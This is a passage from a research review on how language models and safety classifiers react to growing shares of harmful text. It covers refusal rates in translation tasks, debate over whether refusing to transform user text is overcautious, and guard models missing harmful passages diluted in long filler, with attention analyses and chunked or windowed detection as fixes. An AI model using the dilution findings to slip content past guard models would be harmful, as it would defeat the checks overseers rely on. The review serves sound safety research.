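| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.9% | Not tested |
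| GPT-5.2 | 35.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21.7% | −32.2 points |
| Gemma | 11.8% | −48.9 points |
| Llama 2 | 8.7% | −34.4 points |
| Llama 3 | 4.3% | −28.9 points |

In four models, harmful output falls by 29 to 49 percentage points as hateful text grows to fill the input, although the decline isn't perfectly steady. These four differences match whole numbers of passages only if the experiment used 90 of the 94 passages. With 90 passages, the standard error of each difference is at most 7.5 points, so the declines are unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely refused to translate hateful text, no matter how much of the input it took up.

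When the task was to write new posts on the same topic, the rate of harmful output was low throughout. GPT-4 Turbo's rate still fell by 7.4 points over the same range.

### Why this is not yet a refusal curve

These results suggest that some models refuse more often when more of the text is harmful. But a response that contains nothing harmful need not be a refusal:

refusal rate = 1 − harmful-output rate − rate of all other harmless responses

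A 49-point fall in harmful output equals a 49-point rise in refusal only if the last term stays the same. It changed in Vicuna, where a manual check found that harmful output fell at low shares mainly because of unstable output, not refusal.

A model can also refuse only part of a mixed text. When 10% of the text is harmful, it can translate the nine harmless segments and leave out the hateful one, which produces no harmful output. If the whole text is harmful, the model can avoid harmful output only by refusing outright. The rise in outright refusals could therefore be larger than the fall in harmful output.

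Translation also makes refusals harder to label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual safety classifier, reports that a model asked to translate harmful training data refused in Swahili, and a search for English refusal phrases missed the refusal. The project switched to comparing the meaning of each response with a bank of refusals. Refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and genuine content between 0.40 and 0.61. The project also used a second model to reject translations that soften a harmful request or obscure its intent. A refusal study would need a separate category for softened translations, since they are neither refusals nor faithful answers.

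The experiment by Chu and colleagues also had no inputs without harmful text, so it doesn't show how often the models fail to translate ordinary news text of the same length. Without that baseline, researchers can't calculate a false-alarm rate or d'.

### What else changes with the share

When input length is fixed, the amount of harmful text rises with its share. A second experiment helps separate the two by using inputs made up entirely of copies of one hate passage. The share stayed at 100% while the amount grew from about 100 tokens to as much as half of the model's context window.

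When the harmful text was repeated, harmful output fell only slightly in Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and the manual check traced the drop to replies that expressed confusion about the repetition. In Gemma, ten copies of a hate passage produce harmful output about as often as one copy does, but replacing nine of the ten copies with news raises the rate by 49 points. The surrounding harmless text therefore seems to matter more than the number of copies. In Llama 2 and Llama 3, harmful output instead rose by up to 7.8 and 21.1 points, respectively, as the input approached its maximum length, so length alone may make these models less likely to refuse.

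But copies add tokens without adding new content. Chu and colleagues also compared two to five copies of one hate passage with the same number of different hate passages. Different passages led to less harmful output than copies did in Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. With five passages, the difference for GPT-4 Turbo was 30 points. The inputs in both conditions were entirely harmful and about equally long, so neither the share nor the amount of harmful text fully describes the dose.

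One possible explanation is that a single passage can be enough to trigger a refusal. If each passage had an independent 30% chance of triggering one, five different passages would cause a refusal 83% of the time, while five copies of the same passage might do so only 30% of the time. But the experiment drew its additional passages from the same four texts every time, so one especially alarming text could have produced much of the effect.

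Changing the share of hateful text also changes its position. The hateful copies always come first, so the last segment is hateful only when all ten are. In a separate translation test with one hate passage among five segments, Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo produced the least harmful output when the passage came last. Part of their decline near a share of 100% may therefore come from hateful text reaching the end of the input.

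Among the other models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced less harmful output when the passage was in the middle than at the beginning, but only because they skipped the middle of the text. Llama 2's harmful output peaked at 51.1% when the passage came fourth, and Llama 3's at 80.0% when it came third. In the main experiment, by contrast, Llama 3 gave only two harmful responses to the 94 hate passages across all nine tasks. Those passages were longer, though, and a classifier labelled the responses, so dilution may explain only part of the difference.

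### Safety checks and sources of harm

Chu and colleagues also told the six models to check the supplied text for violations before translating it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful output on the original hate passages fell from 100% to 27.7%, and the other five models' rates were below 5%. More than 93.5% of each model's responses matched the result of its own check. Telling the models to skip the check had little effect on harmful output, except in GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate rose by 23.4 percentage points.

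The paper concludes that models can distinguish harmful from harmless text but do not always use this ability. The experiment doesn't show that they have the ability, because every passage was harmful. A model that called every text harmful when asked to check it would have produced the same result. The instruction to check may just have made models more likely to call any text harmful.

In another test, the models wrote posts about a fictional character and were either restricted to the supplied text or allowed to add their own knowledge. The restriction raised harmful output by 31.9 points in GPT-4 Turbo, 23.4 in Vicuna, 12.8 in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.5 in Gemma. Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced none in either condition. Chu and colleagues infer that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than text from the user. A simpler explanation is that a post based entirely on a hateful passage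 is likely to repeat it, whereas a model that can draw on other material can write something milder without refusing.

### What newer models do

The six models in the share experiment date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 were tested in a separate experiment on guard models, where a hate passage made up roughly a fifth of the input and news texts made up the rest. With the guard model that stopped the least, Qwen3 produced harmful translations for 97.9% of the passages, GPT-5.2 for 95.7% and Gemini 3 Pro for 83.0%. These rates are lower bounds for the models on their own, because a guard model that screens inputs can only prevent harmful output. The paper gives no comparable figures for these models at other harmful shares, so the slope of their curves is unknown.

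*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports actual refusals, but only for inputs that consist entirely of a toxic or hateful post. Nine models had to rewrite such posts in non-toxic language, a task that reduces harm. Refusal rates ranged from 3.7% to 20.1% on one dataset and from 2.7% to 16.9% on another, and reached 32.5% on a third, HateXplain. Mixtral refused least often on the first dataset and most often on HateXplain.

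HateXplain contains many more names of social groups, which the paper considers the likely reason for the higher rates. If so, refusal depends partly on salience, even when the share of harmful text is close to 100% throughout. An experiment that varies this share on current models should therefore keep the type of hateful language constant and label refusals, omissions and garbled answers separately.

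### Counting harmful sentences and finding them

A model that refuses more as the harmful share rises must detect the harmful text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) measured detection directly in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They gave Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. The harmful share was 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, and the lists ranged from 600 to 6,000 tokens. Each setting had 128 trials with randomly drawn sentences.

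Recall is the share of harmful sentences that the model lists. Precision is the share of listed sentences that are harmful. Both rose in all three models as harmful text took up more of the input. Macro-F1, which measures performance on harmful and harmless sentences together, rose until harmful text made up about 25% of the input and then levelled off or fell.

For either type of sentence,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

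Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful sentences and the F1 for harmless ones. An invented model that reads lists of 100 sentences shows how it can fall while precision and recall for harmful sentences rise:

| Harmful sentences | Sentences listed | Correctly listed | Precision and recall | F1, harmful | F1, harmless | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
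| 25 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 50 | 34 | 68% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Between the last two rows, the model gets better at finding harmful sentences but wrongly lists 16 of 50 harmless ones, up from 10 of 75. F1 falls more for harmless sentences than it rises for harmful ones.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that models have an implicit expectation of how common harmful content is. The peak in macro-F1 is weak evidence for this, because a detector with fixed error rates can also produce one. If a detector always finds 60% of the harmful sentences and wrongly lists 10% of the harmless ones, its macro-F1 is 0.64 when 5% of the sentences are harmful, 0.76 at 25% and 0.74 at 50%. Its precision rises from 24% to 86% over the same range only because harmful sentences become more common, while its recall stays at 60%. The rise in recall is therefore better evidence that the models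 respond to the share of harmful sentences.

The invented model also shows how a model can estimate how much of a text is harmful but misidentify which sentences are. In every row, it lists the right number of sentences, but it includes a harmless sentence for each harmful one it misses. Ghorbanpour and Fraser similarly found that the models listed close to the right proportion of sentences but often picked the wrong ones.

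The same models flagged far too many sentences when they judged them one at a time. Llama 3 flagged 71.1% of the sentences in the hate-speech collection, although only 38.1% of the collection was hate speech. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that seeing many sentences together helps a model estimate how many are harmful but doesn't give it enough evidence about each one. The models may also be comparing the sentences with each other and listing the worst, which would keep the number flagged reasonable even when individual judgements are poor.

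To test dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser fixed the number of harmful sentences at values from 10 to 100 and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Recall and precision both fell. Precision would fall anyway, because each added harmless sentence is another chance for a false alarm, but the drop in recall means the models missed more of the harmful sentences. The lower share of harmful sentences may not explain the whole drop in recall, because the lists also got longer, and in the other experiment recall fell with length even when the share was fixed.

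Explicit harm was easier to detect than implicit harm, which contains fewer obvious cues such as slurs. When Qwen 2.5 judged single sentences from the offensive-language collection, it detected 86.6% of the explicit cases and 59.1% of the implicit ones. All three models also detected explicit harm better than implicit harm in 1,500-token lists with a harmful share of 25%. Two texts with the same harmful share can therefore be quite different doses, depending on how explicit the harm is.

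The models also generally found harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning of the list and least reliably at the end, although Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two of the three collections. This seems to conflict with the translation experiment, where Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo produced the least harmful output when the hate passage came last, but the two experiments used different models and tasks. One alarming passage just before the response may be enough to cause a refusal, whereas finding every harmful sentence requires judging each sentence in the list.

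### Should the model stop?

Chu and colleagues treat harmful output in these tasks as a failure. They argue that a model should stop when it encounters harmful material, as a conscientious professional would. They say the code of ethics of an international translators' association requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They also cite the US conviction of a man whose support for al-Qaeda included translating extremist books and videos. A translation can spread harm to people who couldn't read the original, for instance by making English advice on bullying available in French.

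OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, takes nearly the opposite position on translation. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to comply with limited requests to translate, summarise, classify or otherwise transform text the user has supplied, even if they would normally have to withhold such output. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so transforming it adds little risk, and that many other tools can do the same. The document names content moderation and annotation as legitimate uses.

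Even with this permission, the model should not add new harmful material, fill in missing parts, or correct errors in instructions for causing harm. It also should not use a link or title from the user to retrieve such material. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise further updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 and mention no change to this rule.

The argument about other tools has some support. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) notes that language models often refuse to translate unsafe text, while conventional translation services typically translate it. The project therefore sent the unsafe part of its training data, about 5% of the total, to Google's service. A refusal can therefore delay a legitimate user without preventing a malicious one from getting the translation.

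Refusals also get in the way of lawful work. A moderator may need to understand a threat in an unfamiliar language, and a court may need the same threat translated as evidence. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) translated posts so that a classifier could check them for toxic language, and found that refusals can severely limit how many posts this method covers. Additional training on translation eliminated refusals in the sample the researchers checked. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) used models to edit social media posts and excluded every refusal from the analysis. If the models mostly refused the more hateful posts, the remaining sample was milder than the original.

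OpenAI's rule would not permit everything in the nine tasks that Chu and colleagues tested. Translating, polishing and summarising mostly transform the user's text, but extending a hateful passage or writing new hateful posts adds material that the rule forbids. The harmful-output rate averaged 41% for the three transformation tasks and 21% for the other six. Much of what Chu and colleagues count as failure may therefore be behaviour OpenAI wants, although polishing instructions for violence could still break the rule. This doesn't establish that the rule caused GPT-5.2's results, because the Model Spec, according to an OpenAI post, defines how the company wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they do behave.

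The central disagreement is about how much harm a transformation adds. Translating a harmful leaflet can help its author reach a new audience or help a moderator remove it. Harmful text makes up the same share of the input in both cases, so that share can't be used to tell them apart, although a user's stated purpose may be evidence of intent.

Researchers need to decide whether a model should refuse to translate hateful text before they can classify refusals as hits or false alarms. If it should refuse, GPT-3.5 Turbo's flat curve shows that the model fails to respond to harmful text, however much of the input that text takes up. Under OpenAI's rule, the refusal rate for a plain translation should be close to zero at every share, so the same curve is nearly ideal.

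## Separating dilution from length in safety classifiers

Many AI services run a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests and responses as safe or unsafe, and block whatever it labels unsafe. The "unsafe" label corresponds to a refusal, so flagging a harmful text is a hit and flagging a harmless one is a false alarm. A guard model normally gives one of two labels, so testing one avoids the partial refusals and garbled translations that complicate experiments on language models.

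If a guard model misses a harmful passage surrounded by harmless text, either the lower harmful share or the greater length could be responsible.

### Neutral filler and copies

To separate dilution from length, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed short passages in neutral filler from English Wikipedia. The passages came from 17 safety datasets, including XSTest and OR-Bench, and were labeled harmful or harmless. The full texts came in eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words, with the passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. Each length had 2,200 texts with a harmful passage and 1,600 with a harmless one. They discarded any piece of filler that a guard model in their screening set flagged on its own.

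A control condition used copies of a single harmful passage to fill the same lengths, so the harmful share stayed at 100% as the text grew.

They tested 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, for 15 configurations in all. With neutral filler, the average detection rate (the share of harmful texts flagged) fell from 73.1% at 256 words to 63.7% at 1,024, 44.9% at 4,096, 32.6% at 16,384 and 23.0% at 32,768, or roughly 5 to 10 points for each doubling of the length. The published comparison with copies gives slightly higher neutral-filler figures, which match the averages without the two loose settings. In that comparison, detection falls from 76.0% to 25.1% with neutral filler but only from 85.4% to 67.5% with copies.

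Guard models differ greatly in how much their detection falls as texts get longer. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's detection of harmful texts fell from 83.7% to 68.9% at the greatest length, while WildGuard's fell from 86.4% to 0.1%. Chen and colleagues' results include some recoveries, although they write that detection fell steadily in all 15 configurations. NemotronGuard V2's detection, for example, rose from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768. Detection in six guard models also fell with filler other than encyclopedia text, by 41 points with chat conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text.

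The same results can be plotted with the harmful share of the text as the dose. In requests, the guard models detected 73.7% of harmful passages that made up at least half of the text and 31.7% of those that made up less than 0.5%. In model responses, detection fell from 83.5% to 33.6% over the same range. Text length also varies along this curve. A passage that makes up less than 0.5% of a 4,096-word text can have at most 20 words, so the lowest group must come mostly from the longest texts.

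Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause of the decline, because detection falls by 51 points with neutral filler and by only 18 with copies. Length clearly isn't the whole explanation, but the two conditions differ in more than share. At 32,768 words, the copies contain 32,768 harmful words, while the text with neutral filler may contain 100. The amount of harmful text could therefore matter as well. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much:

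log-odds of detection = constant + a × log₂(amount) + b × log₂(length)

Adding neutral filler increases only the length, and the log-odds fall by about 0.32 per doubling, so b is about −0.32. Adding copies increases the amount of harmful text and the length together, and the log-odds fall by about 0.15 per doubling, so a is about 0.17. If only the share of harmful text mattered, a and b would cancel out and detection would stay level as copies were added. In these averages, doubling the harmful text offsets only about half of the drop from doubling the length.

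Copies also add no new content, and they occupy every position in the text. In 16,384-word requests with neutral filler, detection was 31 points higher when the passage was at the start or end than when it was in between. Some of the advantage of copies may therefore come from having one at each end.

The control also used only harmful passages. Without a test on copies of harmless passages, the false-alarm rate is unknown, and some guard models may simply be flagging strange, repetitive text.

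### Fewer hits and fewer false alarms

The neutral-filler condition does include harmless passages, so d' and c can be calculated from Chen and colleagues' figures, although they report neither. At 256 words, Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, flags 66.14% of harmful texts and clears 92.12% of harmless ones, so its false-alarm rate is 7.88%. The z-scores of the hit and false-alarm rates are 0.416 and −1.413, which give a d' of 1.83 and a c of 0.50. At 32,768 words, it flags 14.50% of harmful texts and clears 98.25% of harmless ones. Sensitivity (d') falls to 1.05, and the criterion (c) rises to 1.58.

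The same calculation for four other guard models gives similar changes between 256 and 32,768 words:

| Guard model | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% → 14.5% | 7.9% → 1.8% | 1.83 → 1.05 | 0.50 → 1.58 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% → 7.3% | 7.4% → 1.4% | 1.59 → 0.75 | 0.66 → 1.83 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% → 33.5% | 15.3% → 4.8% | 2.19 → 1.24 | −0.07 → 1.05 |
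| PolyGuard | 91.9% → 50.3% | 32.8% → 22.2% | 1.84 → 0.77 | −0.48 → 0.38 |
| GuardReasoner | 88.4% → 44.5% | 18.5% → 10.9% | 2.09 → 1.09 | −0.15 → 0.69 |

Dilution makes these guard models worse at telling harmful texts from harmless ones (lower sensitivity) and biases them against flagging any text (a stricter criterion). For Llama Guard 3, the stricter criterion reduces detection more. On its own, it would have lowered detection to about 25%, while the loss of sensitivity alone would have lowered it to 51% and raised false alarms to 15%.

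A guard model's c can rise even when its cutoff hasn't changed. Many of the harmless passages contain alarming words, as XSTest's questions do, and neutral filler dilutes these too. If the model's evidence is roughly an average over the text, filler pulls it towards the level of ordinary prose for harmful and harmless texts alike. This brings the two distributions closer together, which lowers d', and shifts both down relative to the cutoff, which raises c.

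Chen and colleagues describe performance on harmless texts as flat and report that the share cleared fell by 1.3 points on average, but their figures for the 15 configurations average to a rise of 1.3 points. The share cleared rose by between 3 and 17 points in 11 configurations and fell in the other four, which also gave the most unreadable answers at 32,768 words (6.5% to 39.7%). The scoring counts each unreadable answer as an error, whether the text is harmful or harmless. For WildGuard this produces a d' of about −2.9, which would mean that it flags harmless texts far more readily than harmful ones. A broken output format is the more likely explanation, so researchers should report unreadable answers separately.

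In an independent test, *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found an effect in the same direction by adding Wikipedia documents to requests, as a system does when it looks up background material for the user. With 6,795 harmful requests, adding five documents changed an average of 10.9% of the labels from five guard models, and 72% of these changes replaced a correct label with a wrong one. With 1,569 harmless requests from XSTest and OR-Bench, about 14% of labels changed, but only 33% of those changes did so. Labels shifted towards "safe" in both cases, as a higher criterion would predict.

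The effect grows differently in the two studies. She and colleagues found that a single document caused most of the effect and that going from one document to ten added little. One document of 1,000 characters already reduces a 30-word request to about 15% of the text, so a large first step is compatible with dilution. But detection in LongGuard kept falling well beyond that point. The difference may come from the format, since She and colleagues used a standard template to combine the documents with the request.

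The topic of the filler seems to matter less. In LongGuard, detection was 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was related to the passage. In the other study, related documents changed more request labels than random documents did in three guard models, and fewer in two.

### From attention to the label

Chen and colleagues examined the internals of six guard models to find out why they miss diluted passages. These models combine information from different parts of a text through attention, which is carried out by hundreds of small components called attention heads working in parallel. Each head scores the tokens and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The conversion, called softmax, makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the token's score, so every added token reduces the weight on the others.

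If a harmful passage has 100 tokens, each with an attention score 3 points higher than the filler's, each harmful token gets about 20 times the weight of a filler token (e³ ≈ 20). With 200 tokens of filler, the passage receives 91% of the attention. With 40,000, it receives 5%, even though its scores are the same. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that whenever the scores stay within fixed limits, the weight of each token must eventually shrink in proportion to one over the number of tokens.

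Chen and colleagues propose that filler draws attention away from the harmful passage, which narrows the gap between the guard model's scores for "unsafe" and "safe". The label flips once the score for "safe" is higher. They measured each step at the last token of the input, where the guard model makes its decision. As the length grew 128-fold, from 256 to 32,768 words, attention on the passage fell only by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, so the models partly compensate for dilution. The gap between the two scores narrowed in all six models, and detection fell.

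With copies, attention on the harmful text did not fall, which is unsurprising because the copies make up the whole text. The gap also did not narrow systematically.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether the three measures are correlated for reasons other than length. They had 48 data points, one for each of the six models at each of the eight lengths. After controlling for the logarithm of length, they found correlations of 0.65 between attention and the score gap, 0.83 between the gap and detection, and 0.56 between attention and detection. They say these results are consistent with their mechanism but don't strictly prove causation.

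The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The gap correlates with detection almost by definition, since the sign of the gap determines the label. The 48 points also come from only six models, so consistent differences between models could produce much of the remaining correlation.

Two interventions give causal evidence. Both used texts of 8,192 to 32,768 words, and the six models flagged an average of 47.8% of these texts. In one intervention, Chen and colleagues hid all the filler from the model's attention, and detection rose to 70.2%. When they instead hid the harmful passage and left an equal amount of filler visible, the models still flagged 24.0%. That rate is high for text with no visible harmful content, and the masking may have disrupted the models. The comparison shows that removing filler helps only if the harmful passage remains, but it doesn't show that attention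 weights are the reason.

The other intervention changed attention directly. Chen and colleagues picked the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the passage over the filler and multiplied their attention to it by 2, 4 or 8, which raised detection by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. This is the best evidence that attention contributes to the failure, although the largest gain is less than a third of what hiding the filler achieved. The results probably understate the role of attention, because the intervention changed only a few heads at a single token.

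Length can also reduce accuracy without diluting attention. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the facts of a problem and the question, then masked the added tokens so that the models could attend only to the relevant text. Accuracy on school mathematics still fell by 19.6 points for a Llama model and 15.1 for a Mistral model. With the added tokens masked, only the greater distance between the facts and the question can explain the fall. These were not safety tasks, but a similar effect might explain part of the decline that Chen and colleagues found with copies.

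### Checking a text in pieces

If a guard model misses a harmful passage because it is a small part of the text, a simple remedy is chunked detection, which cuts the text into segments and checks each one separately. The whole text counts as unsafe if the guard model flags any segment. A 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word text but 39% of a 256-word segment that contains it.

Chen and colleagues chose the segment length based on the input's length and whether it was a request or a response, and they kept any "unsafe" label that the guard model gave to the undivided text. Across six guard models, the average F1 for harmful texts rose from 0.65 to 0.82. Weak guard models gained the most, while PolyGuard gained almost nothing on average across five tests. On two sets of attacks that bury harmful requests in long inputs, detection rose from 73.6% to 100% on one and from 65.0% to 81.3%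 on the other.

False alarms rose too, from 16.9% to 29.4% on the main test. Going by the published averages, detection rose from roughly 54% to 84%, which would raise d' from about 1.0 to 1.5 and lower c from about 0.4 to −0.2. Chunking therefore seems to restore some sensitivity, but part of the gain in detection comes from flagging more text overall.

The false alarms follow from checking many segments. If each harmless segment has a probability f of being flagged and the segments are independent, then

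false-alarm rate for the whole text = 1 − (1 − f)^N

where N is the number of segments. With f = 0.2%, the rate is 12% for 64 segments and 64% for 512. When Chen and colleagues cut 32,768-word texts into 64 segments of 512 words, the actual rate was 34.9%. With 512 segments of 64 words, it was 75.5%. Ordinary text could produce even more false alarms, since the filler in this test had already passed a screening by guard models.

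Chunking also requires more computation. At the greatest length, it made the guard models process 2.9 times as many tokens. It can also miss harm that is apparent only when a reader combines distant parts of a text.

An alternative that needs less computation leaves the text whole and sharpens the attention of the heads that best pick out harmful passages. This raised F1 to 0.76, with 21.9% false alarms and at most 1.8 times the tokens, but it requires access to the model's internals. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find documents in very long inputs to the same spreading of attention. One remedy it tests multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, so that the relevant text's advantage grows with the amount of filler.

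Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show especially clearly why averaging causes dilution. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Theirs looked for requests to help with cyberattacks, and they trained these versions only on short texts. The probes differ in how they combine the scores of individual tokens:

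| Method of combining token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

An average over all tokens depends on the harmful share of the text, so it is nearly useless when a short request sits in a large body of code. The highest token score depends only on the local peak, but a longer text gives more chances for a harmless token to score high by accident. Averaging over short windows avoids most of both problems. On the long texts, d' is about 0.2 for the average over all tokens and 4.1 for the windowed average. Unlike chunked detection, windowed averaging needs only one pass through the text.

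### Which designs separate share, amount and length

Refusals may follow a different pattern from a guard model's labels. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks that required software tools and added up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Because the harmful request stayed the same, its share of the prompt again fell as the length grew.

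This table compares the main designs, including the ten-segment translation test and the sentence-listing test:

| Design | Outcome | Share | Amount | Length | Repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, ten segments | Harmful output | Varies | Varies | Fixed | Varies |
| Chu and colleagues, copies only | Harmful output | Fixed | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Chu and colleagues, copies or different passages | Harmful output | Fixed | Fixed within each pair | Fixed within each pair | Varies |
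| Ghorbanpour and Fraser, share at four lengths | Sentences found | Varies | Varies | Varies separately | None |
| Ghorbanpour and Fraser, added sentences | Sentences found | Varies | Fixed | Varies | None |
| Chen and colleagues, neutral filler | Guard label | Varies | Fixed | Varies | None |
| Chen and colleagues, copies | Guard label | Fixed | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| She and colleagues, added documents | Guard label | Varies | Fixed | Varies | None |
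| Hadeliya and colleagues, added text | Refusal | Varies | Fixed | Varies | None |

Only Ghorbanpour and Fraser crossed several shares with several lengths, and they measured detection. An experiment on refusal could use a similar grid, with the amount of harmful text and the total length as its two factors. The cells of this one show the resulting harmful share:

| Harmful tokens | 1,600 tokens in total | 6,400 in total | 25,600 in total |
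|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.25% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 400 | 25% | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| 1,600 | 100% | 25% | 6.25% |

The task, such as translating the text, would be the same in every cell. If only the amount matters, the refusal rate will be the same across each row, and if only the length matters, it will be the same down each column. If only the share matters, the three cells at 6.25% will have the same refusal rate, although the text in the last is 16 times as long as in the first. The formula for guard models also applies here, with refusal in place of detection. If only the share matters, a and b will be equal and opposite, and if only the amount matters, b will be zero.

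To separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the amount of harmful text, the researcher would make two versions of each text with 400 or 1,600 harmful tokens, one with copies of a single 100-token passage and one with different passages. That gives 15 versions in total. Each needs a harmless counterpart of the same length and structure, with ordinary passages in place of the harmful ones, so that every version has its own false-alarm rate, d' and c. With 50 sets of passages, random positions and four responses to each text, the experiment would take 6,000 responses and about 67 million input tokens per model.

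A smaller set of texts could use blank space as filler, as Du and colleagues did in another of their tests. If refusal changes as much with blank space as with news or encyclopedia text, the added length is enough to explain the change. If it changes only with real text, the content of the filler matters.

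## How much single words change refusal

Experiments on the share and amount of harmful content usually count every harmful word equally, but words differ in salience, or how strongly they suggest harm. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested blank images) scored 71,583 words and tested whether the scores predict refusal.

"Dose-Response Curves for Refusal: How Language Models React to Increasing Harmful Content" covers eight open models from four families, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and uses only English text. The paper develops its method on Qwen3.5-4B and repeats the main tests on the other seven models. It counts a response as a refusal if any sentence declines the request, even if the model then does what the user asked, so the refusal rates may be somewhat too high.

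### A score for every word

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called its internal state, at each token of a prompt. The state at the last tokens before the response reflects the whole prompt and determines how the response begins. Zhang and colleagues looked for a common change that harmful words cause in this state.

They recorded the state with a harmful word such as "bomb" at the end of a prompt, then with a neutral word of similar length, and subtracted the second state from the first. The subtraction removes whatever the two versions share, including the effect of having a stray word at the end. With 24 word pairs and 96 prompts, this gives 2,304 differences, each of which has four parts:

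difference = shared shift + prompt effect + word effect + interaction

The shared shift is the average of all the differences. Suppose the state were a single number, and two harmful words raised it by 3 and 5 on one prompt and by 1 and 3 on another. The shared shift is then 3. The first prompt adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, while the first word subtracts 1 and the second adds 1. Every word appears with every prompt, so these effects cancel in the average. The interaction is whatever a particular combination of word and prompt adds beyond the shared shift and these separate effects, and it is zero in this example.

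At one of the two token positions measured in Qwen3.5-4B, the shared shift made up 30% of the squared size of the differences, the prompt effect 32%, the word effect 15% and the interaction 23%. The reaction therefore depends heavily on the prompt, but different harmful words push the model's state in similar directions. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with the shared shift, where 1 means the same direction. The other three words, all names of weapons, also had the weakest effect on refusal.

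The researchers then recalculated the shared shift several times, each time leaving out some prompts and words for testing. In the combinations left out, the harmful word moved the state in the expected direction 95% of the time. Larger movements tended to come with larger increases in refusal (a rank correlation of 0.65), even after the researchers removed the average effect of each prompt and each word.

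To score a word, they added it to 48 harmless OR-Bench prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refuses and measured how far the state moved in the direction of the shared shift:

score = average movement along the shared shift / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the prompts' positions along that direction, measured across OR-Bench's Hard-1K subset. A score of 0.5 means the word moves the state half a standard deviation towards refusal. The median word scores −0.09, and 98% of words score between −1.16 and 0.47. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes score highest.

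A word's salience score depends on the type of prompt it appears in. The word rankings from two halves of the original 48 prompts were almost identical (correlation 0.95). But scores from 40 prompts that the model almost never refuses had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the original scores, and "bomb" fell from the 97th percentile to the 70th.

A word's effect also depends on the model. Rank correlations between the eight models' scores range from 0.29 to 0.81. Still, 60 words are in the top 1% for all eight models, whereas unrelated rankings would almost certainly have none in common. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, found a similar partial overlap among 25 models. They trained a small classifier to imitate each model's refusals and identified the words that most influenced it. Models from the same family often had similar triggers,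 and some triggers ranked highly across families.

A simpler way to measure salience is to use an attribution method to find the word in a prompt that contributes most to a refusal. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) marked the words likely to cause refusal in a set of test prompts and compared them with the results of three attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The best method was 82% accurate and the worst 71%. These methods explain one prompt at a time, whereas a score for each word can also predict how that word will affect refusal in new prompts.

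### Adding a word to a prompt

In the first behavioural test, Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated harmful word to 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. The second test used words from across the whole range of scores. The table shows the results of both:

| Model | Refusal of original prompts | Refusal with a harmful word at the end | Highest-scoring minus lowest-scoring words, second test |
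|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10% | 20% | 71 points |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22% | 60% | 39 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22% | 59% | 53 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17% | 63% | 50 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22% | 71% | 32 points |
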